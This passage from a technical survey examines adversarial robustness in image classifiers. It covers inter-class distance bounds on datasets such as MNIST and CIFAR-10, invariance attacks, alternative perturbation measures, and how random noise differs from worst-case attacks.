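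### Half the distance between two classes

Risse and colleagues measured the inter-class distance, the distance from an example to the nearest example of a different class. The table gives the smallest and largest values in each data set, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Examples | Smallest ℓ∞ | Largest ℓ∞ | Smallest ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 3.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
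| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 3.61 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 98,139 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 5.24 |
| Human activity (sensor data) | 2,947 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| German traffic signs | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Suppose two images of different classes are a distance D apart. Their average is a valid image at distance D/2 from each. Once ε reaches D/2, an attacker can turn either image into this average. Any classifier gives the average a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the originals, so no classifier can be robust at both. For the closest pairs, D/2 is 0.44 on MNIST, 0.135 (about 34/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.035 (about 9/255) on the traffic signs.

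Risse and colleagues give a higher threshold for CIFAR-10, writing that any classifier must trade accuracy for robustness from about 0.25. That is close to the full distance between the two images, at which an attacker can turn one into the other. At that distance, a classifier that is robust at the first image must mislabel the second even without an attack. Between half the distance and the full distance, a classifier can still label both images correctly, but it can be robust at only one.

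They also call a budget of 0.3 reasonable for MNIST and impossible for the traffic signs. Both statements are consistent with the half-distance argument. At 0.31, which is half the largest distance, every traffic sign in the sample conflicts with at least one sign of another class.

These distances come from subsets, and adding examples can lower the minimum but not raise it. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues searched full training sets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

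| Data set | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Half of it | Usual ℓ∞ budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) | 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) | 8/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 (23/255) | 0.005 |

The usual perturbation budgets are all less than half the minimum distance between examples with different labels. For SVHN, this is true only because Yang and colleagues removed three examples, including a duplicated image with conflicting labels. A single labelling error like this can reduce the minimum distance to zero.

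Yang and colleagues also prove a converse. If examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every example correctly and still does so after any change smaller than r. One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest example. If s is less than r, a change of size s leaves an example s from where it started and at least 2r − s from every example of another class. Since 2r − s is greater than s, the nearest example still has the correct label. They conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on these data sets.

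The proof covers only the examples used to build the classifier, and new images can be a different matter. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, tried the nearest-example rule under ℓ∞ and found that it misclassified 82% of CIFAR-10 test images. (Their table labels this figure as accuracy, but their text describes it as a high error rate.)

The half-distance argument gives the budget at which the first conflict appears, but not how many examples a classifier must fail on at larger budgets. If one image conflicts with a hundred others, failing on that one is enough. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, calculate the best possible result by listing every group of examples from different classes that can all be perturbed to the same point within the budget. In each group, the probabilities of correct answers can sum to at most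 1. A linear program then finds the highest average probability of a correct answer that satisfies these limits.

When three equally common examples from different classes have perturbation ranges that overlap only in pairs, a classifier that can randomize its answers can be right half the time on each. If all three ranges share a point, the best average accuracy is one third. Dai and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks fall well short of the optimum, and that the gap is much larger with several classes than with two.

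### Why not use class means?

The distance between class means is easier to compute, but it can overestimate or underestimate the budget at which classes first conflict. Suppose each input is a single brightness value. One class has examples at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45, and the other has examples at 0.55, 0.8 and 0.9. The means are 0.25 and 0.75, so half the distance between them is 0.25. But the examples at 0.45 and 0.55 conflict at a budget of only 0.05, because both can be moved to 0.5.

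Now suppose one class has examples at 0 and 1, and the other has all its examples at 0.5. A classifier can withstand every change below 0.25, even though both class means are 0.5, which suggests that no robustness is possible. Photographs may be closer to this second case, because averaging thousands of them gives a blur that resembles none of them.

Averaging the distances between classes also hides the closest pairs. Park and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 had a larger average distance (0.371 versus 0.309) but a much smaller minimum (0.067 versus 0.211). Half of 0.067 is about 8.5/255, barely above the usual budget of 8/255.

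### Distance between classes and measured robustness

The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites several theoretical results suggesting that robustness should improve as classes move apart. Experiments show that distance is only part of the explanation. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered images in ways that leave them easy to recognise, and adversarially trained a new network on each version. On CIFAR-10, pushing pixel values towards 0 and 1 raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.2% to 79.7%, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. The distance between classes rose along with robust accuracy.

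To separate the effect of inter-class distance from other causes, Ding and colleagues compared three versions of MNIST: smoothed digits, the original digits, and digits with every pixel rounded to black or white. They reduced the contrast of the last two until all three versions had the same distance, 7.12 by their measure. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 91.3% for the smoothed digits, 94.6% for the originals and 98.6% for the black-and-white ones. The error rate varied by a factor of six at the same distance.

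### Invariance attacks

The half-distance argument considers only images in the data set. An attacker can also create new images, some of which belong to another class at much smaller distances. Tramèr and colleagues study invariance attacks, which change an image's true label but not the classifier's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial attack.

The researchers' automatic attack on MNIST takes a digit and searches the training set for the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then moves the digit towards that image within the perturbation budget. For ℓ0, it also groups the pixels that differ between the two images and tries changing only some of the groups. One of the researchers altered 50 further test images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them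 agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automatic (about 26 of 784 pixels on average) | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

A budget of 0.3 is standard for MNIST and less than half the smallest distance, but it was enough to change what people saw in at least a fifth of the images. A better attack or a more patient editor might succeed more often, so these success rates are lower bounds on how often a change of that size can alter the label.

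Networks that were more robust in the usual sense did worse on these images. Among the automatically generated ℓ∞ examples at 0.3 whose human label changed, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained against PGD at 0.3 never did. These percentages come from few images, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend when they trained a series of networks at increasing perturbation budgets.

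A network with a correct proof of robustness can still disagree with people about what a perturbed image shows. One MNIST network was proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.4. On the automatically generated examples of that size, it matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. A network that always kept its original, correct answer would agree with people about as often, because people had changed their answer on 37% of the automatically generated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

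Tramèr and colleagues explain how a network can do this and still score well on ordinary test images. MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits, so features that are of little use for recognising handwriting in general can predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST, and small changes to each pixel hardly affect that number. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made networks' labels match people's more often, but networks trained at large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method had yet improved resistance to invariance attacks while preserving resistance to ordinary ones.

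### Class changes at 8/255

The standard CIFAR-10 budget is less than a third of the half-distance, but it too can alter the true class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They showed the 2,629 altered images it misclassified to three team members and GPT-4. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence, which left 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, and the rest showed no clear object.

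If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The attack didn't cause every invalid image, because the same people also misclassified some of the unaltered versions, though their accuracy on those was about 25 points higher. The count of 727 is also approximate, because there were only three human judges, all from the research team. Still, a perfect score at 8/255 is probably not a sensible target for CIFAR-10, even though its examples are far enough apart to allow one.

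### Equal size, different meaning

A smaller budget would exclude these class changes, but also many harmless perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. The noise changes each of the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input by about 0.05, while the pineapple concentrates the change on the bird. Similarly, an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, but random noise of that size doesn't change what the image shows.

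To avoid this problem, a distance measure would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying the images. Anyone who had one could classify each new image perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest neighbour.

### A bound from weighted averages

In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones look for a tighter limit by considering weighted averages of examples as well as the examples themselves. For each example x, they take its nearest neighbours in another class, as many as there are input values, and find the weighted average of these neighbours that is closest to x. Their bound, R*, is the smallest distance between any x in the data set and its closest weighted average.

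For example, let x be (0, 0) and let its neighbours from the other class be (1, 2) and (1, −2). Each neighbour is 2.24 away, so the half-distance is 1.12. But the point (1, 0), midway between the neighbours, is only 1 away from x. If x must withstand a change of that size, (1, 0) has to get the same label as x, and no straight line can separate it from both neighbours. The boundary has to bend. (If the neighbours must withstand changes of the same size, a straight line fails from 0.5, so a more complex boundary can be necessary below R* too.)

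| Data set | Half the smallest ℓ2 distance | R* |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |

R* is tighter than the half-distance only for SVHN and CIFAR-10. Another table in the paper gives 1.003 and 0.525 for SVHN. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 is just below R*. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with a larger ℓ2 norm, since altering 340 values by that amount already gives a norm of 0.578, but most changes of that size don't lead to the critical weighted average.

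Kienitz and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 averages closer than the global half-distance were mostly blurs with no recognisable object. They argue that requiring the original label for such images adds label noise, so R* should also limit the budget used in training. The evidence for this is mixed. Only 132 averages met that condition, and adding them to the training set had no measurable effect. Adding a larger set of 26,608 averages, each closer than half its own example's distance to the other class, lowered test accuracy when the averages kept the original label. When they were given the neighbours' label instead, accuracy rose on CIFAR-10 and fell on SVHN.

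### Measuring direction as well as size

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, replace the norm with a measure called Projected Displacement (PD). It rates a change by how far it moves an image towards examples of other classes. For an image x and a training example z of another class, let u be the direction from x to z, scaled to length 1. The rating of a change δ is the largest value, over all such examples, of

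(δ · u) / (½‖z − x‖),

with negative values counted as zero. To save time, they use 50 representative examples per class.

If x is (0, 0) and the only example of another class is (4, 0), the change (1, 0) gets a rating of 0.5 and (2, 0) gets 1. The changes (0, 1) and (−1, 0) both get 0, although they have the same length as (1, 0).

In one test, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip all had an ℓ∞ norm of 240/255. The PD rating was 0.38 for altered colour saturation, 0.82 for Gaussian noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for a change that turned the photograph into an image of another class. Rating the change of class highest is sensible, but a limit of 1 would also exclude the motion blur, which leaves the rose hip recognisable.

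Muthukumar and colleagues then applied 150 corruptions (30 types at five strengths each) to 5,000 ImageNet images. They compared the average ratings of these corruptions with those of replacing an image with one from a different class. A single PD limit could exclude the replacements and keep most of the corruptions, but no ℓ∞ limit could. DreamSim, a neural network tuned to human judgements of similarity, did about as well, but PD needs no trained network.

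Replacing a whole image is easy to detect, but PD can miss a small edit that changes the class, because the rating can't exceed the ℓ2 length of the change divided by half the distance to the nearest representative. The goldfinch edit has a length of 19, so PD would rate it below 1 unless a representative of another class were within 38 of the photograph. The paper proves that every class change gets a rating of at least 1, but only for an ideal version of PD that knows the true class boundaries.

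The researchers also tested six defended ImageNet networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, with and without an additional PD limit of 16/255. The limit raised the best network's robust accuracy from 25% to 32%, and another's from 4% to 17%. Some increase is inevitable because the attacker has fewer changes to choose from. The size of the increase is less certain because the researchers ran AutoAttack under ℓ∞ alone, then adjusted its results to meet the PD limit. An attack designed for both limits would probably find more errors.

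## Does the nearest point of the boundary say how likely failure is?

The adversarial distance r(x) is the distance from x to the closest error. It doesn't measure how much of the surrounding space is misclassified, which could be almost none or almost all. An attacker needs only one error, but sensor noise and measurement mistakes are not directed at the closest one, so the chance that they cause a failure depends on how much of the space the classifier gets wrong.

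Scher and Trügler (2022) make this objection in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, in response to a proposal to use the distance to the nearest differently classified input as a general robustness score. They suggest describing the likely perturbations of each input by a probability distribution and calculating the chance that the prediction changes.

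### Noise and a flat boundary

As in randomised smoothing, suppose every pixel value receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and ignore the limits on pixel values. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to a flat boundary matters, and it also has standard deviation σ, so the chance of an error is

Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With r = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, this is Φ(−2), or 2.3%.

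For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise in this example is about 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 13.9 long, or 28 times r. It rarely causes an error because it is nearly parallel to the boundary. Typical noise is shorter than r only if σ is below about 0.009.

When boundaries are flat and the noise is the same for every input, ranking inputs by r also ranks them by their chance of error. If the noise differs between inputs, this can fail even for a linear classifier. At r = 0.5, an input whose noise perpendicular to the boundary has a standard deviation of 0.25 has a 2.3% chance of error, while an input with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a chance of about three in ten million.

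### Equal distances, unequal odds

Scher and Trügler also work out a boundary with a corner. A classifier assigns class 1 if both of two input values exceed their thresholds, and class 0 otherwise. With σ = 0.25, three inputs at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary have these chances of error:

| Position of the input | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| Class 1, at 0.5 from both walls of the corner | 4.5% |
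| Either class, near one wall and far from the corner | 2.3% |
| Class 0, diagonally opposite the tip of the corner | 0.6% |

More walls make the difference larger. An input at 0.5 from each of 30 perpendicular walls fails half the time.

To estimate the chance of failure for a real classifier, Scher and Trügler drew 10,000 random perturbations per input and counted how often the prediction changed. They did this on two small data sets, one of flower measurements and one of radar signals, and ranked the test inputs by this count and by distance to the boundary. The two rankings partly disagreed. Their agreement also depended on the assumed size of the noise, which comes from the application, not the classifier.

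Their most realistic test used a network that predicts from ten weather variables whether visibility at Graz airport is below 10 km. The weather data included ten alternative versions of each hour, which show how uncertain the variables are and how their errors are correlated. For many hours the prediction almost never changed under this uncertainty, and the probability of a change was at most 50% for every hour. Distances to the boundary alone could not have shown this, because they don't account for the uncertainty of the data.

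Sampling can estimate the probability of failure without exploring the whole neighbourhood of an input. With 10,000 draws and a true probability of 2.3%, the standard error is 0.15 percentage points in any number of dimensions. Scher and Trügler consider their method unsuitable for inputs with many dimensions because sampling can't explore the whole neighbourhood, but the harder problems are describing realistic noise for thousands of pixels and measuring very small probabilities.

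### The square root of the dimension

In a space with d dimensions, a random change has to be about √d times as long as the best adversarial change, which has length r, to reach a flat boundary. This is because a random step of length 1 moves only about 1/√d perpendicular to the boundary. The factor √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and nearly 400 for a typical ImageNet input.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends this comparison to an attacker who can freely combine m random directions. The shortest successful change is then about √(d/m) times as long as r. If m is a hundredth of the number of dimensions d, the change is only about ten times as long as r and may still be hard to see.

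The proof gives tight limits when m is at least about 250, but very loose ones for a single random direction, which may run almost parallel to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and values of m between a hundredth and a quarter of d. The average measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted distance.

### What curvature does

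The √d rule needs a nearly flat boundary. A sphere of radius R curves away from a flat surface that touches it by about s²/(2R) at a sideways distance s. Noise of length 13.9 moves an image sideways by almost that much, so a radius of 192 shifts the boundary by 13.9²/384 ≈ 0.5, as much as r itself. With r = 0.5 and σ = 0.25 as before:

| Shape of the boundary | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| Sphere of radius 192 enclosing the input | 50% |
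| Flat | 2.3% |
| Sphere of radius 192 enclosing the errors | 0.003% |

The greatest distance between two valid CIFAR-10 images is 55, so a sphere of radius 192 would look almost flat over that distance. Its curvature still has a large effect because the sphere bends the same way in thousands of directions at once. In a real network's boundary, bends in opposite directions partly cancel.

Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, taken at the point where that ball is smallest. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, their theorem requires this radius to be at least 15,360 times r. They could not measure the radius on real networks, so they plotted flat slices through the boundaries of three networks. The slices showed little curvature except where the regions of three classes meet.

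The close agreement in their experiment is weaker evidence about fully random noise than it appears. The changes there used a hundredth of the dimensions and were about ten times as long as r. The shift due to curvature grows with the square of the length, so fully random noise, at 55 times the length of r, would be about 30 times as sensitive to the same curvature.

### Persistence

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, turn the noise test into a measure for each input. They choose a probability γ, usually 0.7, and look for the largest σ up to which the noisy input keeps its class with at least that probability. This σ is the input's persistence, and they find it by bisection. (Randomised smoothing works the other way round, fixing σ and measuring the probability.)

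On a flat boundary, persistence at γ = 0.7 is r/Φ⁻¹(0.7) ≈ 1.9r, so it gives no information beyond the distance r. It does add information when the boundary is curved. The three shapes in the table above all have r = 0.5, but their persistence values are about 0.22, 0.95 and unlimited.

Bell and colleagues compared natural images with adversarial ones, here measuring how well each image keeps the class that the network currently gives it. These are some of their averages:

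| Network and data | Natural images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, MNIST | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units, MNIST | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels, MNIST | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet goldfinches | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet goldfinches | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

In the larger networks, it is much easier to move an altered image out of the wrong class than to move the original out of the right one. The simplest networks are an exception because fooling them takes such a large change that the altered image ends up deep inside the wrong class.

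Part of the difference arises because an attack that stops just past the boundary leaves the image very close to it, where low persistence is expected. In a more informative test, Bell and colleagues measured persistence along a straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG-16 labels an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped abruptly around the point where the line crossed the boundary, whereas a flat boundary would make it fall steadily to zero and rise at the same rate on the other side. This suggests that the boundary curves around the adversarial region. The plot covers only one pair of images.

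### Passing a noise test while open to attack

A classifier can withstand large amounts of random noise and still have an error very close to almost every input. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a limit on how often noise finds such errors. If the boundary is flat and the perturbation is a random point within a distance s of the input, the chance of crossing is at most

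½ (1 − r²/s²)^(d/2).

For 3,072 dimensions and s = 10r, this is about one in ten million.

The effect was tested on pairs of classes from three data sets and on two ImageNet networks with all 1,000 classes. For each image on which an attack could fool the classifier, the test drew 2,000 random perturbations of up to a given multiple of the size of the attack's perturbation. An image counted as failing if any of the 2,000 changed the classifier's label for it.

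| Test images | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled by the attack | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Of these, failing at 2 times the length | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | not measured | not measured |
| At 5 times | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | not measured | not measured |
| At 10 times | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

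On ImageNet, thousands of perturbations, up to ten times as long as a successful attack, left nearly all the vulnerable images correctly labelled.

The CIFAR-10 figure of 40.6% is far above the roughly 0.02% that the formula gives for a flat boundary with 2,000 draws. Curvature may explain the gap, or the attack may have missed closer errors. If the distances the attack found were typically about 1.6 times the true ones, a flat boundary would also give a failure rate of around 40%.

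Sutton and colleagues conclude that the number of random noise samples needed to detect vulnerability grows exponentially with the dimension, which holds if the length of the noise stays fixed. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ per pixel gets longer in proportion to √d, and its chance of causing an error at a flat boundary doesn't fall. In the 2.3% example, one noisy copy in 44 is wrong. Sutton and colleagues' warning about noise as a defence has more direct support, because training CIFAR-10 networks with even large random perturbations did little to reduce their vulnerability to attack and considerably lowered their accuracy.

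### Between random and worst case

Is an adversarial example a sign that many similar perturbations would also fail, or an isolated accident? Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measures this by sampling perturbations that lean towards the attack's direction:

1. Take the direction v of a perturbation found by an attack.
2. Add κv to standard Gaussian noise, where κ sets how strongly the result leans towards v.
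3. Rescale the result to the size of the original perturbation, and check whether the network is wrong.

The directional perturbation risk is the share of 256 such samples that the model misclassifies. At κ = 0 the samples are pure noise, and as κ grows they approach the attack. Rossolini uses the fourth root of the dimension as a reference value for κ, which is about 20 for ImageNet. At that value, a typical sample in ℓ2 is still at an angle of 87 degrees to the attack.

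Here are the results for an undefended ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet images. Rossolini's directional noisy attack averages gradients over ten noisy copies at each step.

| Attack | Success, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Risk at κ ≈ 20 | Success, ℓ2 2.0 | Risk at κ ≈ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional noisy | 99.5% | 17.8% | 97.3% | 26.6% |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% | 88.3% | 20.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 100% | 6.9% |

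PGD succeeds on every image, but perturbations that lean only slightly in its direction rarely cause errors. FGSM succeeds less often but finds directions that lead to larger regions of error. On a flat boundary, the better-aimed ℓ2 attack would have the higher risk, so PGD must often be finding narrow regions of error. The directional noisy attack has an advantage in this comparison because it optimises a quantity close to the one in the table. Rossolini calls the reference value of κ an empirical choice, and a different choice would change the percentages.

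High attack success rates therefore greatly overstate the danger from random noise. In a separate test with up to 700,000 random perturbations per image, finding even one error was still much less common than a successful attack, except at large budgets. Rossolini found that images at risk for small κ were mostly ones the network was unsure about, so confidence may help identify inputs at risk from noise, although it is a poor guide to vulnerability under attack.

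### How much boundary is nearby?

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate the area of the decision boundary near the data. They sample 100,000 random points near training images, usually within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2, and use FGSM to check whether each point has a boundary within a much smaller distance ε, such as 0.003. For a small ε, the points within ε of a smooth surface fill a volume of about 2ε times its area, so the share of sampled points with a boundary within ε is proportional to the boundary's area. FGSM can miss a nearby boundary, so the estimate tends to be too low.

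FGSM works in ℓ∞ and the area formula in ℓ2, so they also prove that the ratio of the ℓ2 distance to the ℓ∞ distance is nearly constant for a random flat boundary. The printed value for high dimensions, about 0.8, can't be right, because an ℓ2 distance is never smaller than the ℓ∞ distance. With the missing factor of √d included, the ratio is about 44 for CIFAR-10. A constant factor doesn't affect comparisons between networks.

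They trained networks with different rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, and repeated each setting ten times. For convolutional networks, the boundary near the training images was usually smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On MNIST with one training method, the boundary was smallest at a rate of 0.3 and accuracy was best at 0.4. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern.

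These experiments concern accuracy on new images, and Burfitt and colleagues don't compare boundary volume with accuracy under attack. Boundary volume also doesn't give the probability of error. On a line, one error region of length 0.1 has two boundary points, while ten regions of length 0.01 have twenty. The second case has ten times as much boundary, but a random point is equally likely to land on an error in both cases.

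### When someone chooses the change

The case for r(x) against an attacker still holds. In the curvature example, random noise causes an error 50%, 2.3% or 0.003% of the time, but an attacker who can make any change of length 0.5 succeeds in all three cases. Correctly classified space around the input offers no protection if the attacker can find a direction that leads to the error, which is often possible using gradients.

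The choice of measure should therefore depend on where the perturbations come from. The adversarial distance and the robustness curve suit an attacker with full control of the input. If the attacker controls only some directions, the relevant distance is to the nearest error in those directions. The √(d/m) rule approximates this distance when the directions are random. For known sensor or measurement noise, the suitable measure is the error rate on samples of that noise. Persistence is useful when the form of the noise is known but its strength isn't, because it gives the strength that an input can tolerate. Directional perturbation risk helps to judge whether an error found by an attack belongs to a wider region. Boundary volume is for now a tool for studying how networks generalise.
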